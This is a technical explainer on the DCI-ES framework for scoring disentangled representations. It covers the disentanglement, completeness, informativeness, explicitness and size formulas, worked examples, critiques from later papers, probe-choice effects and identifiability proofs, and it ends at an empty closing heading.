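# DCI-ES: Cian Eastwood's extended framework for evaluating disentangled representations

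## The original DCI scores and the objections to them

DCI-ES is a set of five scores for judging how well a learned representation recovers the known quantities that generated a dataset. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness, informativeness, explicitness and size. Many machine-learning models compress an image or a sound into a short list of numbers. Researchers call such a representation disentangled when each number tracks one recognisable property of the input, such as an object's colour or the angle of the camera, and does not change when the other properties do. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues noted in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022), their review of the field's metrics, that there is no definition everyone accepts beyond that intuition.

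The first three scores, usually shortened to DCI, date from 2018. Most people then judged disentanglement by eye, by changing one number in the representation, generating a new image and seeing what changed. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three measurements instead. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) restated these scores and added the other two.

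All five need data whose generating quantities are known. To check whether a number in a representation tracks the colour of a teapot, an evaluator must know the teapot's colour in every image. For ordinary photographs, no one has a full list of what varies, let alone the values. These values are known for images rendered by a graphics program, so evaluators work mostly with those. Eastwood and Williams accepted this as a limit of their framework and added that disentanglement was far from solved even for such data.

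### How the three scores work

A *factor* (z) is one of the K known quantities that generated the data. The *code* (c) is the learned representation of an input. It is a list of L numbers, each called a *code variable*. In an ideal code, each factor has one code variable that is a rescaled copy of it. The code variables can be in any order, and any extra ones contain no information about the factors.

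To see how far a real code is from this, an evaluator trains a *probe*, a second model that predicts the factors from the code. The trained probe yields an L × K *importance matrix* R, whose entry R_ij is the contribution of code variable i to predicting factor j. In DCI-ES each column sums to one, so R_ij is variable i's share of the total contribution to predicting factor j.

Disentanglement (D) asks whether each code variable matters for only one factor, so it works along the rows. Divide each entry by its row total to get P_ij, then compute

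D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

The sum is the negative of the row's entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. D_i is 1 if the code variable matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each row's share of the total importance (the row total divided by K), so a dead code variable hardly affects it.

Completeness (C) runs the other way and asks whether each factor depends on only one code variable:

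C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

The overall C is the plain average over factors.

Informativeness (I) is one minus the prediction error of the best probe, averaged over the factors. It does not use R. In the older paper, Eastwood and Williams reported the error itself under this name, so lower numbers are better there.

For example, a code with two variables and two factors might have R = [[0.9, 0.2], [0.1, 0.8]]. The first row totals 1.1, so its shares are 0.818 and 0.182. The second row totals 0.9, so its shares are 0.111 and 0.889.

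| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Row entropy | D_i | Row weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code variable 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.55 |
| Code variable 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.45 |
| Column entropy | 0.469 | 0.722 | | | |
| C_j | 0.531 | 0.278 | | | |

D is 0.55 × 0.316 + 0.45 × 0.497, or about 0.40. C is the mean of 0.531 and 0.278, also about 0.40. These scores may seem low for a code whose large entries are all in the right places. They are low because entropy rises steeply when even a little importance shifts away from the main entry. A 0.9/0.1 split already lowers the score by nearly half.

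A code can also score high on D and low on C, or the reverse. If three code variables all copy the object's colour and nothing else, D is perfect and C is poor. If one code variable mixes colour and size while no other carries either, C is perfect and D is poor. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a perfect D guarantees a perfect C when the code represents every factor and has exactly as many variables as there are factors.

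### The teapot test

Eastwood and Williams tried the scores on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot. Five factors varied independently: two viewing angles (azimuth and elevation) and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared four models, each with 10 code variables. The first was principal components analysis (PCA), a classical linear method of compression. The second was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. The third was β-VAE, a version of the VAE with stronger pressure towards independent code variables. The fourth was InfoGAN, an image generator trained to keep its input numbers recoverable from the image.

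The original DCI scores use two kinds of probe, lasso and random forests. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and the size of a code variable's weight is its importance. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a code variable's importance is the share of the trees' splits that use it.

| Model | D, Lasso | C, Lasso | Error, Lasso | D, forest | C, forest | Error, forest |
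|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

For the same code, InfoGAN's disentanglement score (D) was 0.75 with Lasso and 0.91 with random forests. Changing the probe also changed the ranking of the models. InfoGAN had the lowest prediction error with Lasso, but the highest of the three neural networks with random forests. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret unless the probe is named.

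### Objections that DCI-ES takes up

Eastwood and Williams, who proposed the scores, raised the first objection themselves. They wrote that I depends on the probe's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent. A linear probe extracts only information that the code holds in linear form, so a large error under Lasso can mean that the information is missing or that it is encoded nonlinearly. For this reason, they thought the random forest gave the better estimate of I. *DCI-ES* takes I from the best probe and measures ease of extraction with a separate score, explicitness (E), computed from how the loss falls as probe capacity grows.

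Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) had already used the word explicitness with another meaning. Their paper, *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently proposed nearly the same three criteria as DCI and called them modularity, compactness and explicitness. They measured explicitness with logistic regression, a linear classifier. For each value of each factor, they trained a classifier on the whole code to separate that value from the rest, then averaged the classifiers' performance.

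Ridgeway and Mozer explain why this matters in their appendix, using two codes that each hold one full bit of information about a factor. A straight line separates the factor's two values in one code but not in the other. They call the first code more explicit because recovering the factor from it takes less computation. A linear probe's score still cannot distinguish a code that lacks the information from one that holds it in a nonlinear form. DCI-ES therefore measures the amount of information (I) separately from the capacity needed to extract it (E).

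Ridgeway and Mozer also disliked having to choose the strength of the Lasso penalty and the depth of the trees before computing DCI scores. DCI-ES partly addresses this objection by computing E over a range of capacities, which makes tree depth part of what the score measures. However, D and C still come from whichever trained probe the evaluator picks.

A more practical objection was that the original scores limited the choice of probe. D and C need an importance matrix, and in 2018 that required a probe with built-in importances, which ruled out most neural networks. DCI-ES allows any probe by using a method that computes importances without access to the probe's internals.

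The 2018 formulas are reasonable descriptions of an ideal code, but Eastwood and Williams also did not prove that a code with perfect scores contains the true factors. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) objected that the conventional metrics all lacked theoretical guarantees. DCI-ES supplies some for DCI by connecting the scores to identifiability, the recovery of the true factors up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. It is not a reply to Sepliarskaia and colleagues or to Carbonneau and colleagues, since it cites neither, and most of what those two papers found about DCI still applies.

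### Objections that it leaves open

Sepliarskaia and colleagues assessed five metrics against two requirements. A metric must give every disentangled code a high score and every entangled code a low score. They argue that "DCI", by which they mean only the D score, fails both.

For the first failure, they imagine 11 factors and 11 code variables, where each variable puts 0.8 of its importance on its own factor and 0.02 on each of the other ten. D is only 0.6. Some penalty is arguably fair, since a fifth of each variable's importance belongs to other factors, but the ordering is harder to defend. D would have been about 0.79 if the remaining 0.2 had all gone to one other factor, yet a variable that clearly mixes two factors seems no better than one with faint traces of ten.

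The second example has two factors and two code variables. The first variable fully captures its factor, while the second captures almost nothing, with importances of 0.01 and 0.09 for the two factors. Yet D is 0.957. The row weights, meant to discount dead variables, also discount the only variable that carries the second factor. Scaling the columns to one, as DCI-ES does, leaves D at 0.96, because the scaling hides how badly the probe predicts that factor. The loss should show up in I, so the example is a stronger objection to reading D alone than to using all three scores together. But some papers report only D.

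Carbonneau and colleagues judge DCI more favorably. They tested metrics on artificial codes built from known factors, so they knew the right score in advance, and judged DCI with random forests the best all-round metric in their review. They list three drawbacks: it takes some expertise to tune, it was by far the slowest metric they ran, and it needs a good deal of data. Tuning matters because a forest that overfits makes the code look more informative, and less disentangled and complete, than it is.

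The Lasso version did worse in two of their tests. In one, they replaced the code with pure noise, and D and C still came out above 0.3. The penalty sets some weights to zero but not others, which creates a pattern in R even though the probe predicts nothing. In the other, they copied each factor into several code variables. With eight code variables, the formula gives a C of about 0.67 for two copies of each factor and about 0.33 for four. Random forests gave 0.7 and 0.4. Lasso gave 1.0 both times, because it keeps one copy of each factor and drops the others. DCI-ES allows Lasso, so anyone who uses it should check I before relying on D or C.

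Another unresolved objection concerns rotation. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of a perfect code preserves all the information but makes each factor affect several code variables, which lowers both D and C. They think a good metric should not penalize this. Eastwood and Williams had already conceded part of the point: for some data the factors can be recovered only up to a rotation, in which case I remains valid but D and C do not. The scores in DCI-ES still refer to individual code variables. This is the right test for someone who wants to change one property by adjusting one variable, but it matters less to someone who only plans to feed the code into another network.

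Researchers also disagree about whether completeness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer left it out of their definition of disentanglement. Storing an angle as its sine and cosine takes two code variables, but it preserves the closeness of 359 degrees to 0, which a single number loses. Eastwood and Williams did not expect ordinary models to fit a circular factor into one variable, and their results were consistent with this. With random forests, InfoGAN's C was 0.59 for azimuth and at least 0.91 for each of the other four factors. DCI-ES keeps C as a separate score, so a reader can discount it where a factor is circular.

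### Failure cases found since

Two later papers examine information in code variables that have low values in the importance matrix. *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, a 2023 conference paper by Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues, used synthetic vowels generated from five factors. Three of the factors were formants, the resonances that give a vowel its character. The researchers trained a variant of the VAE with eight code variables and computed DCI with boosted decision trees. The matrix looked excellent for the formants, each with 98 to 100 per cent of its importance on a single code variable.

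Zhang and colleagues then deleted the most important code variable for each factor, trained a new probe on the rest, and repeated this until one variable remained. The probes still predicted the factors with decent accuracy after the supposedly essential variable was removed. For the first formant, the variable initially ranked second did not rank first until five steps later.

This affects D and C, which are both computed from R, but not I, which depends only on how well a probe performs with the whole code. A probe that finds one good source for a factor gains little from using a second. Much the same thing happened with Lasso and the copied factors, but here it also affects tree probes, which had handled exact copies well. Zhang and colleagues cite DCI-ES and recommend their deletion test as an extra check with any probe. Importances computed from outside a trained model do not obviously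 help, since they too describe what that model uses.

Their remedy sets each entry of R to the mutual information between a code variable and a factor, divided by the factor's entropy, so it needs no probe. On the vowels, this agreed better than ordinary DCI with the importance ranking found by deletion, but ordinary DCI sometimes agreed better for rotation and azimuth in image datasets.

In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024) describe two faults in existing metrics. The first is that the metrics let one code variable represent several factors. In the example from their 2023 preprint, one code variable predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy, and a second is noise. The code then improves because the second variable starts to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy, but Mahon and colleagues calculate that the average of D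 and C falls and I does not change.

The average hides opposite changes in D and C. If importance is measured as accuracy above chance, with columns scaled to one, D rises from 0 to 0.27, as it should, while C falls from 1 to 0.50 because two variables now encode shape. This fall is consistent with C's definition. The problem is averaging C with D, which the DCI papers do not do. The example is still a reason for caution about C, because its score was perfect for a code that had encoded both factors in one variable.

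The second fault is that the scores can miss information spread over several code variables. Suppose a factor is 1 exactly when two binary code variables differ. Neither variable alone helps predict the factor, but together they determine it. A linear probe misses this relationship, so it doesn't appear in R, and D can stay high. The toy case didn't settle the matter for tree probes, so Mahon and colleagues ran experiments with six models on three image datasets.

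Neuron knockout, one of their two new metrics, resembles the deletion test. It assigns each factor its own code variable, removes that variable and measures how far a neural network's accuracy drops. For β-VAE on 3dshapes, a dataset of simple rendered objects, the network predicted the factors with 99.8 per cent accuracy and lost only 8 points after the removal. D, at 0.42, did not overstate the model's disentanglement. It ranked the six models on that dataset in the same order as neuron knockout, but the rankings differed on the other two datasets.

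Mahon and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on the code could recognise combinations of shape and size that it had never seen together. Across all models and datasets, accuracy correlated at 0.46 with D, 0.41 with C and 0.54 with I. It correlated at 0.85 with their other metric, which measures how well a single assigned code variable predicts each factor. Accuracy was close to chance on two of the three datasets, so most of the useful variation comes from six models on 3dshapes, where accuracy correlated at 0.82 with C.

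## Computing explicitness and size, and choosing the probe

*DCI-ES* argues that probe capacity needs its own score by comparing three codes for the same images: a noisy copy of the true factors, the raw pixels, and a linear mixture in which every code variable is a weighted sum of all the factors. A linear probe predicts the factors well from the noisy copy, and extra capacity hardly helps because no probe can remove the noise. A linear probe does badly on the raw pixels, but a large enough network reaches a lower loss on them than any probe does on the noisy copy. A linear probe recovers the factors perfectly from the mixture, even though D is 0.

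The pixels need a large network, while the mixture needs only a linear model. Explicitness (E) measures this difference, which informativeness (I) and disentanglement (D) do not capture.

### From a loss-capacity curve to E

To compute E, an evaluator works through five steps.

1. Choose a class of probes, such as random forests, and a measure of capacity for that class, such as maximum tree depth.
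2. Fix a list of rising capacities κ_1, …, κ_T. The largest should let every code under comparison reach its lowest loss.
3. For each factor, train one probe at each capacity and measure its loss ℓ_t on test data. Plotting these losses against capacity gives the loss-capacity curve.
4. Find the code's own lowest loss, ℓ_min, and the step t* at which the curve first reaches it. Compute the area between the curve and ℓ_min up to that step.
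5. Divide the area by a normaliser, subtract the result from one, and average over the factors.

The area uses the trapezoidal rule:

Area = Σ (from t = 2 to t*) [(ℓ_{t−1} + ℓ_t)/2 − ℓ_min] × (κ_t − κ_{t−1})

For each factor,

E = 1 − Area / [½ (κ_T − κ_1)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

Here ℓ_base is the loss of a predictor that ignores the code, for example by always guessing the factor's mean, and ℓ_best is the best possible loss, usually 0. The normaliser is the area of the triangle formed when the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base at the smallest capacity to ℓ_best at the largest. A code with that curve gets E = 0. If the smallest probe already reaches the lowest loss, the area is zero and E is 1. If the loss stays high until the probes are large, E is negative, down to a limit of −1.

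Suppose a probe has losses of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at capacities 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a baseline loss of 1 and a best possible loss of 0. The lowest loss, 0.1, first appears at capacity 2. The first interval contributes 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and the next contributes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10, so the area is 0.45. The normaliser is ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, and E = 1 − 0.45/1.5 = 0.70.

If the same four losses are placed at capacities 0, 1, 10 and 100, the area becomes 0.35 + 0.9 = 1.25, the normaliser becomes 50, and E rises to 0.975, even though the code and the probes are the same and only the units on the horizontal axis have changed. E also depends on where the axis ends. If the evaluator adds capacities 4 and 5 to the original list and the loss stays at 0.1, E rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

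Three more invented codes show what else can move the score.

| Code | Losses | E at 0, 1, 2, 3 | E at 0, 1, 10, 100 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Late improver | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Partial code | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pure noise | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The late improver has a higher E than the worked example on one scale and a lower E on the other, so changing the scale can reverse a ranking. E also means little without the informativeness score, I. Pure noise gets a perfect E because the smallest probe does as well as any other. The partial code is a less obvious case. Its loss is at least as high as the worked example's at every capacity, but its E is higher because a larger probe has no further information to extract.

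### Other curves for judging a code

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plotted a probe's loss against the number of training examples instead of the probe's capacity. These loss-data curves suit someone who wants to know how many labelled examples a code will save. In one of their examples, which resembles the noisy copy and the raw pixels, the label is the parity (odd or even) of certain bits in a string of d bits. A noisy copy of the label gives its best accuracy at once, while the raw bits allow perfect accuracy, but only after somewhat more than d examples. An evaluator would therefore pick the noisy copy with few examples and the raw bits with many.

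To avoid this, Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss in advance and count the examples needed to reach it. The same method would work on a loss-capacity curve. With a target loss of 0.3, the late improver needs capacity 0, the worked example needs capacity 1, and the partial code and pure noise never reach the target. Noise can score 1 on E because E has no such target.

*DCI-ES* also states that researchers had not yet used loss-capacity curves to assess representations. This overlooks *Pareto Probing*, in which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plotted probe accuracy against probe complexity for representations of words and scored each representation by the area under the curve of best accuracies. Their score depends on accuracy itself, whereas E depends only on how far the loss is from the lowest loss the code reaches. They found that simple probes favoured a code that only identifies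 each word over BERT, a language model that uses the whole sentence, even on tasks about grammar. They also warned that the choice of complexity measure affects the findings, and advised publishing the curves along with the score, which is good advice for E too.

### Importances for neural-network probes

To compute D and C with a neural network, *DCI-ES* takes the importances from SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it through the predictive power of a set of inputs. For a probe and a set S of code variables,

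v(S) = loss with no code variables − loss with only the variables in S

A variable's contribution depends on which other variables the probe already uses. SAGE therefore adds the variables one at a time, measures how much each one lowers the loss, and averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a probe's loss for one factor is 1.0 with neither of two code variables, 0.4 with c_1 alone, 0.7 with c_2 alone and 0.3 with both. Adding c_1 lowers the loss by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes after c_2, so its value is the average, 0.5. For c_2 the reductions are 0.3 and 0.1, so its value is 0.2. Dividing both values by their sum, 0.7, which is also the total reduction in loss, gives the factor's column of R, 0.71 and 0.29.

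SAGE also handles Mahon and colleagues' example of a factor that two code variables can predict only together. If the probe has learned the relationship, whichever variable is added second removes all of the loss, so each gets half the importance.

The number of possible sets doubles with every added variable, so in practice SAGE samples random orders. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small share, such as 1 per cent, of the spread between the highest and lowest values. A variable that does not help can get a slightly negative estimate. Entries in R must be non-negative, so an evaluator has to deal with any negative estimates before scaling the columns.

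A trained network needs all its inputs, so SAGE has to fill in the missing variables and average the resulting predictions. Ideally the filled-in values would fit the remaining variables, but that is hard to do, and *DCI-ES* draws them from the whole dataset regardless of fit. Covert and colleagues point out that a variable the probe ignores then gets an importance of exactly zero, which suits D and C. They also point out that two perfectly correlated variables can get different importances, and that some of the filled-in combinations never occur in real data.

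*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can give importance to an input that a model does not use if that input correlates with one it does use. This objection applies to the ideal version of SAGE, not to the simpler sampling in DCI-ES. The simpler sampling can instead miss a second copy of the same information, much as the tree probes did in the deletion tests by Zhang and colleagues. A high SAGE value is also not enough reason to keep a code variable and drop the rest, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples in which Shapley values are unsuitable for choosing a subset of inputs.

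### Scores on MPI3D-Real and Cars3D

*DCI-ES* tests the scores on two image datasets. MPI3D-Real has about a million photographs of a robot arm holding an object. Its seven factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two rotations of the arm. Cars3D has about 17,500 rendered images of cars. Its three factors are camera elevation, azimuth and car type, which has 183 values.

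The experiments compare six codes. Three are the noisy factors, the factors mixed linearly with almost equal weights, and the raw pixels. Two come from a VAE and a β-VAE and have 10 variables each. The last has 512 variables and comes from ResNet18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and their co-authors used three classes of probe:

- Neural networks, starting with a linear model and then adding two hidden layers of growing width. Capacity is the logarithm of one plus the number of parameters beyond those of the linear model.
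- Random Fourier features, which pass the code through between 16 and 131,072 randomly chosen wave functions and fit a linear model to the results. Capacity is the logarithm of the number of functions.
- Random forests of 100 trees, with maximum depth from 1 to 32 as the capacity.

They used SAGE for the neural networks and Fourier features, and the forests' built-in importances. Each score is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.05. These are the results with neural-network probes:

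| Code | MPI3D: D | C | I | E | Cars3D: D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet network | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
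| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

On MPI3D-Real, the linearly mixed factors and the VAE have almost the same D (0.13 and 0.15) and almost the same I. Only their E scores differ clearly, at 1.0 for the mixed factors and 0.71 for the VAE. The β-VAE has three times the VAE's D but nearly the same E, so its extra pressure towards independent code variables did little to make the factors easier to extract.

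In theory the mixture's D is 0, but its measured D is 0.13 on MPI3D-Real and 0.21 on Cars3D. The VAE's scores of 0.15 and 0.18 are therefore no evidence of disentanglement.

On MPI3D-Real, the raw pixels end with a higher I than the noisy copy of the factors under all three classes of probe, as the opening argument predicts. On Cars3D, they do so only with neural networks. With random forests, the pixels reach an I of 0.86, against 0.92 for the noisy copy, probably because Cars3D's 12,600 training images are too few for forests to learn the factors from pixels. The "best probe" in the definition of I is therefore the best one that can be trained on the available data.

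*On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, an earlier poster by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, shows why E should be read alongside I. With neural-network probes on MPI3D-Real, it reported an E of 0.81 for the β-VAE, well above the VAE's 0.71, but the β-VAE's I was only 0.74. In the final paper, the β-VAE's I is 0.96 and its E is 0.74. The VAE's scores are identical in both versions, so the β-VAE itself probably changed. Judged by E alone, the earlier β-VAE would seem easier to use, even though it captured less information.

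### Size

The fifth score compares the number of factors with the number of code variables:

S = K / L

S is 1 when the two match, below 1 for an overcomplete code (one with more variables than there are factors) and above 1 when the code has fewer variables than factors. It involves no probe and no data. *DCI-ES* includes it because larger codes tend to score better on I and E, as a set of autoencoders trained on MPI3D-Real shows. Like a VAE, an autoencoder compresses its input and rebuilds it. Neural-network probes gave these scores:

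| Code variables | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

As the code grows to 10 variables, I rises while E hardly changes. Beyond 10, I is close to its maximum and E rises from 0.72 to 0.93. The loss-capacity curves show that this rise in E comes from the low-capacity end, where a linear probe does far better on large codes than on small ones.

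Part of this advantage comes from how the experiment measures capacity. A linear probe needs one weight per code variable for each number it predicts, so it has 100 times as many weights on the 500-variable code as on the 5-variable one. The capacity scale subtracts the linear model's parameters, which puts both probes at zero. *DCI-ES* acknowledges that larger codes get more parameters this way. S does not correct for this, and there is no formula for the E to expect at a given S. But S does show that a code with an E of 0.93 used 500 variables to describe seven factors, and that it would be fairer to compare it with another code of about that size.

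### How the probe changes the result

The same six codes get quite different scores from different classes of probe. These are the values of D and E on MPI3D-Real:

| Code | D: neural network | D: Fourier | D: forest | E: neural network | E: Fourier | E: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
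| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet network | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

With random forests, raw pixels get a D of 0.84, more than twice that of the β-VAE, even though raw pixels are not disentangled. With neural networks and SAGE, the same pixels get 0.22. The forest score is probably high because there are so many pixels. Neighbouring pixels hold nearly the same information, so the trees that predict one factor rarely split on exactly the same pixels as the trees that predict another, and each pixel seems to matter for a single factor. The same effect could inflate D in a paper that reports only a forest-based score for a very wide code.

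E depends just as much on the probe. The linearly mixed factors have the highest E of the six codes with neural networks and the second lowest with forests. A linear model can undo the mixture in one step, but a tree splits on one code variable at a time, so it can only approximate a weighted sum with many small splits, which takes a deep tree. Both scores are valid, because *DCI-ES* treats ease of use as relative to the intended use. An evaluator should therefore choose as the probe the kind of model that will eventually use the code.

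A more flexible probe can also lower D for a perfect code. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) considers two factors, one a fixed function of the other, and a code that copies each factor into its own variable. A nonlinear probe can predict the dependent factor from either variable, so it may spread importance over both, which lowers D below 1. A linear probe may not capture the relationship, which can leave D higher. When factors depend on each other, a difference in D between two probes may therefore reflect the data rather than the code.

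The capacity scale is also a choice, and *DCI-ES* notes that E depends strongly on it. Tree depth is a natural measure of capacity for forests, but researchers have not agreed on a measure for neural networks. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and their co-authors recomputed E with logarithmic and linear scales, and the ranking of the codes barely changed, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. This suggests that the choice of scale has little effect on rankings among codes like these, but E values from different scales are still not comparable. The late improver above also shows that rankings can still reverse when a code's loss is still falling at the largest capacities.

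These choices matter for recent work on language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) computed D, C, I and E for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as many features, few of them active at once. They labelled generated sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. D, I and E were high for every type of sparse autoencoder tested, but not for the original activations. C was low for the sparse autoencoders.

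Mueller and colleagues computed I with linear probes, although the framework calls for the best probe of any capacity. This matters little when I is high, since a better probe could only raise it. Leaving out S matters more, because a sparse autoencoder has more variables than the activations it encodes, and some of its advantage in E could come from width alone. Mueller and colleagues also used impurity-based importances, which gave raw pixels a D of 0.84, so a high D for such wide codes needs to be compared with a baseline of the same width.

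## What perfect scores prove about recovering the true factors

Under certain conditions, perfect DCI-ES scores prove that a code contains the true factors, changed only in harmless ways such as reordering. *DCI-ES* takes its idea of a harmless change from identifiability research, the study of when data is enough to recover the quantities that generated it.

### Three grades of recovery

Much of that research concerns independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover source signals from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if two different parameter settings can never produce the same distribution of data. When each recording is a weighted sum of independent, non-Gaussian sources, ICA can recover everything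 except the sources' order, scale and sign. It can't do this for Gaussian (bell-curve) sources because rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

Nonlinear mixtures are harder because independence alone cannot pick out the true components. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 1952 method for building a set of independent components around almost any function of the data. Extra structure helps. For example, if each source depends strongly enough on its own past, ICA can recover it up to a separate function for each source. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) cites another result, in which an extra observed variable allows recovery up to a linear transformation. That paper belongs to causal representation learning, where researchers also want the recovered variables to have a causal meaning.

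In ICA, a model is identifiable if the factors can in principle be recovered from the data. DCI-ES scores instead evaluate a single code against factors the evaluator already knows. Perfect scores show that this code recovered the factors, but they do not guarantee that the next training run will.

The scores relate to three grades of recovery. *DCI-ES* assumes that every factor and code variable has mean zero and variance one, so it does not treat scale separately.

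- **Sign and order.** Each code variable is one factor or its negative. In symbols, c = Pz, where P has a single 1 or −1 in each row and column.
- **Order and one function per factor.** Each code variable is an invertible function of one factor, such as its cube.
- **Invertible linear map.** c = Az for an invertible matrix A. Each code variable may mix all the factors, but a linear probe can undo the mixing.

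A code that recovers the factors up to sign and order also meets the other two definitions. Neither of those two implies the other. A code that cubes each factor keeps the factors separate but is not linear in them, while a code made of their sums and differences is linear but mixes them.

### Why D = C = 1 makes R a permutation matrix

Suppose that D = C = 1 and that the code has as many variables as there are factors (K = L).

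1. C is the plain average of the column scores, and none of them can exceed 1, so all of them equal 1. Each column of R then has zero entropy and a single non-zero entry. Columns sum to one, so that entry is 1. R therefore contains exactly K ones, and everything else is zero.
2. D is a weighted average of the row scores, so every row with a positive weight also scores 1 and has a single non-zero entry.
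3. A row of zeros has no weight, so D = 1 does not rule it out. The proof in *DCI-ES* skips this case, but counting settles it. No two of the K ones share a row, so they fill K rows, and R has only K rows. None can be empty.
4. R has a single 1 in each row and each column, which makes it a permutation matrix.

If L is larger than K, then by the same count, L − K rows are all zeros. D and C can then be perfect while the unused code variables contain anything, including mixtures of the factors.

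### From the importance matrix to the factors

So far, the result describes only which variables the probe appears to use. To draw a conclusion about the code itself, we also need I = 1, which means that the probe predicts every factor exactly.

When a linear probe gets perfect scores, the factors z equal Wᵀc, where c is the code. Each entry R_ij is the absolute weight |w_ij| divided by its column total, and R is a permutation matrix. W therefore has one non-zero weight in each row and column, so each factor equals a weight times one code variable. The factor and the code variable both have variance one, so the weight must be 1 or −1, and the code matches the factors up to sign and order.

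For a nonlinear probe, the proof assumes that z = f(c), where f is invertible and differentiable. It also requires that the importance R_ij be zero only if the probe ignores code variable c_i when it predicts factor z_j. Column j of R has a single non-zero entry, in some row i, so the probe predicts z_j from c_i alone and z_j = f_j(c_i). If two values of c_i gave the same z_j, f would not be invertible. So c_i is an invertible function of z_j.

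*DCI-ES* states the linear-map result without proof, but a short argument works if the lowest-capacity probe is linear, K = L, and no factor is a weighted sum of the others. E = 1 means that the linear probe reaches the code's lowest loss, and I = 1 means that this loss is zero, so z = Wᵀc. If W had no inverse, some weighted sum of the factors would always be zero, which would make one factor a weighted sum of the others. W is therefore invertible, and the code is a linear map of the factors.

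| Scores equal to 1 | Recovery that they prove | Needs the condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | Up to sign and order | Yes |
| D, C and I | Up to order and one function per factor | Yes |
| I and E | Up to an invertible linear map | No |

All three rows assume that K = L and that the lowest-capacity probe is linear. In theory, the linearly mixed code has D = C = 0 and I = E = 1, so only the last row applies. The noisy copy of the factors has D = C = E = 1 but I = 0.9, so no row applies. *DCI-ES* suggests using the score furthest from 1 to diagnose how recovery failed. This works for these two codes, since D reveals the mixing in the first and I reveals the lost information in the second.

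### Where the proofs stop applying

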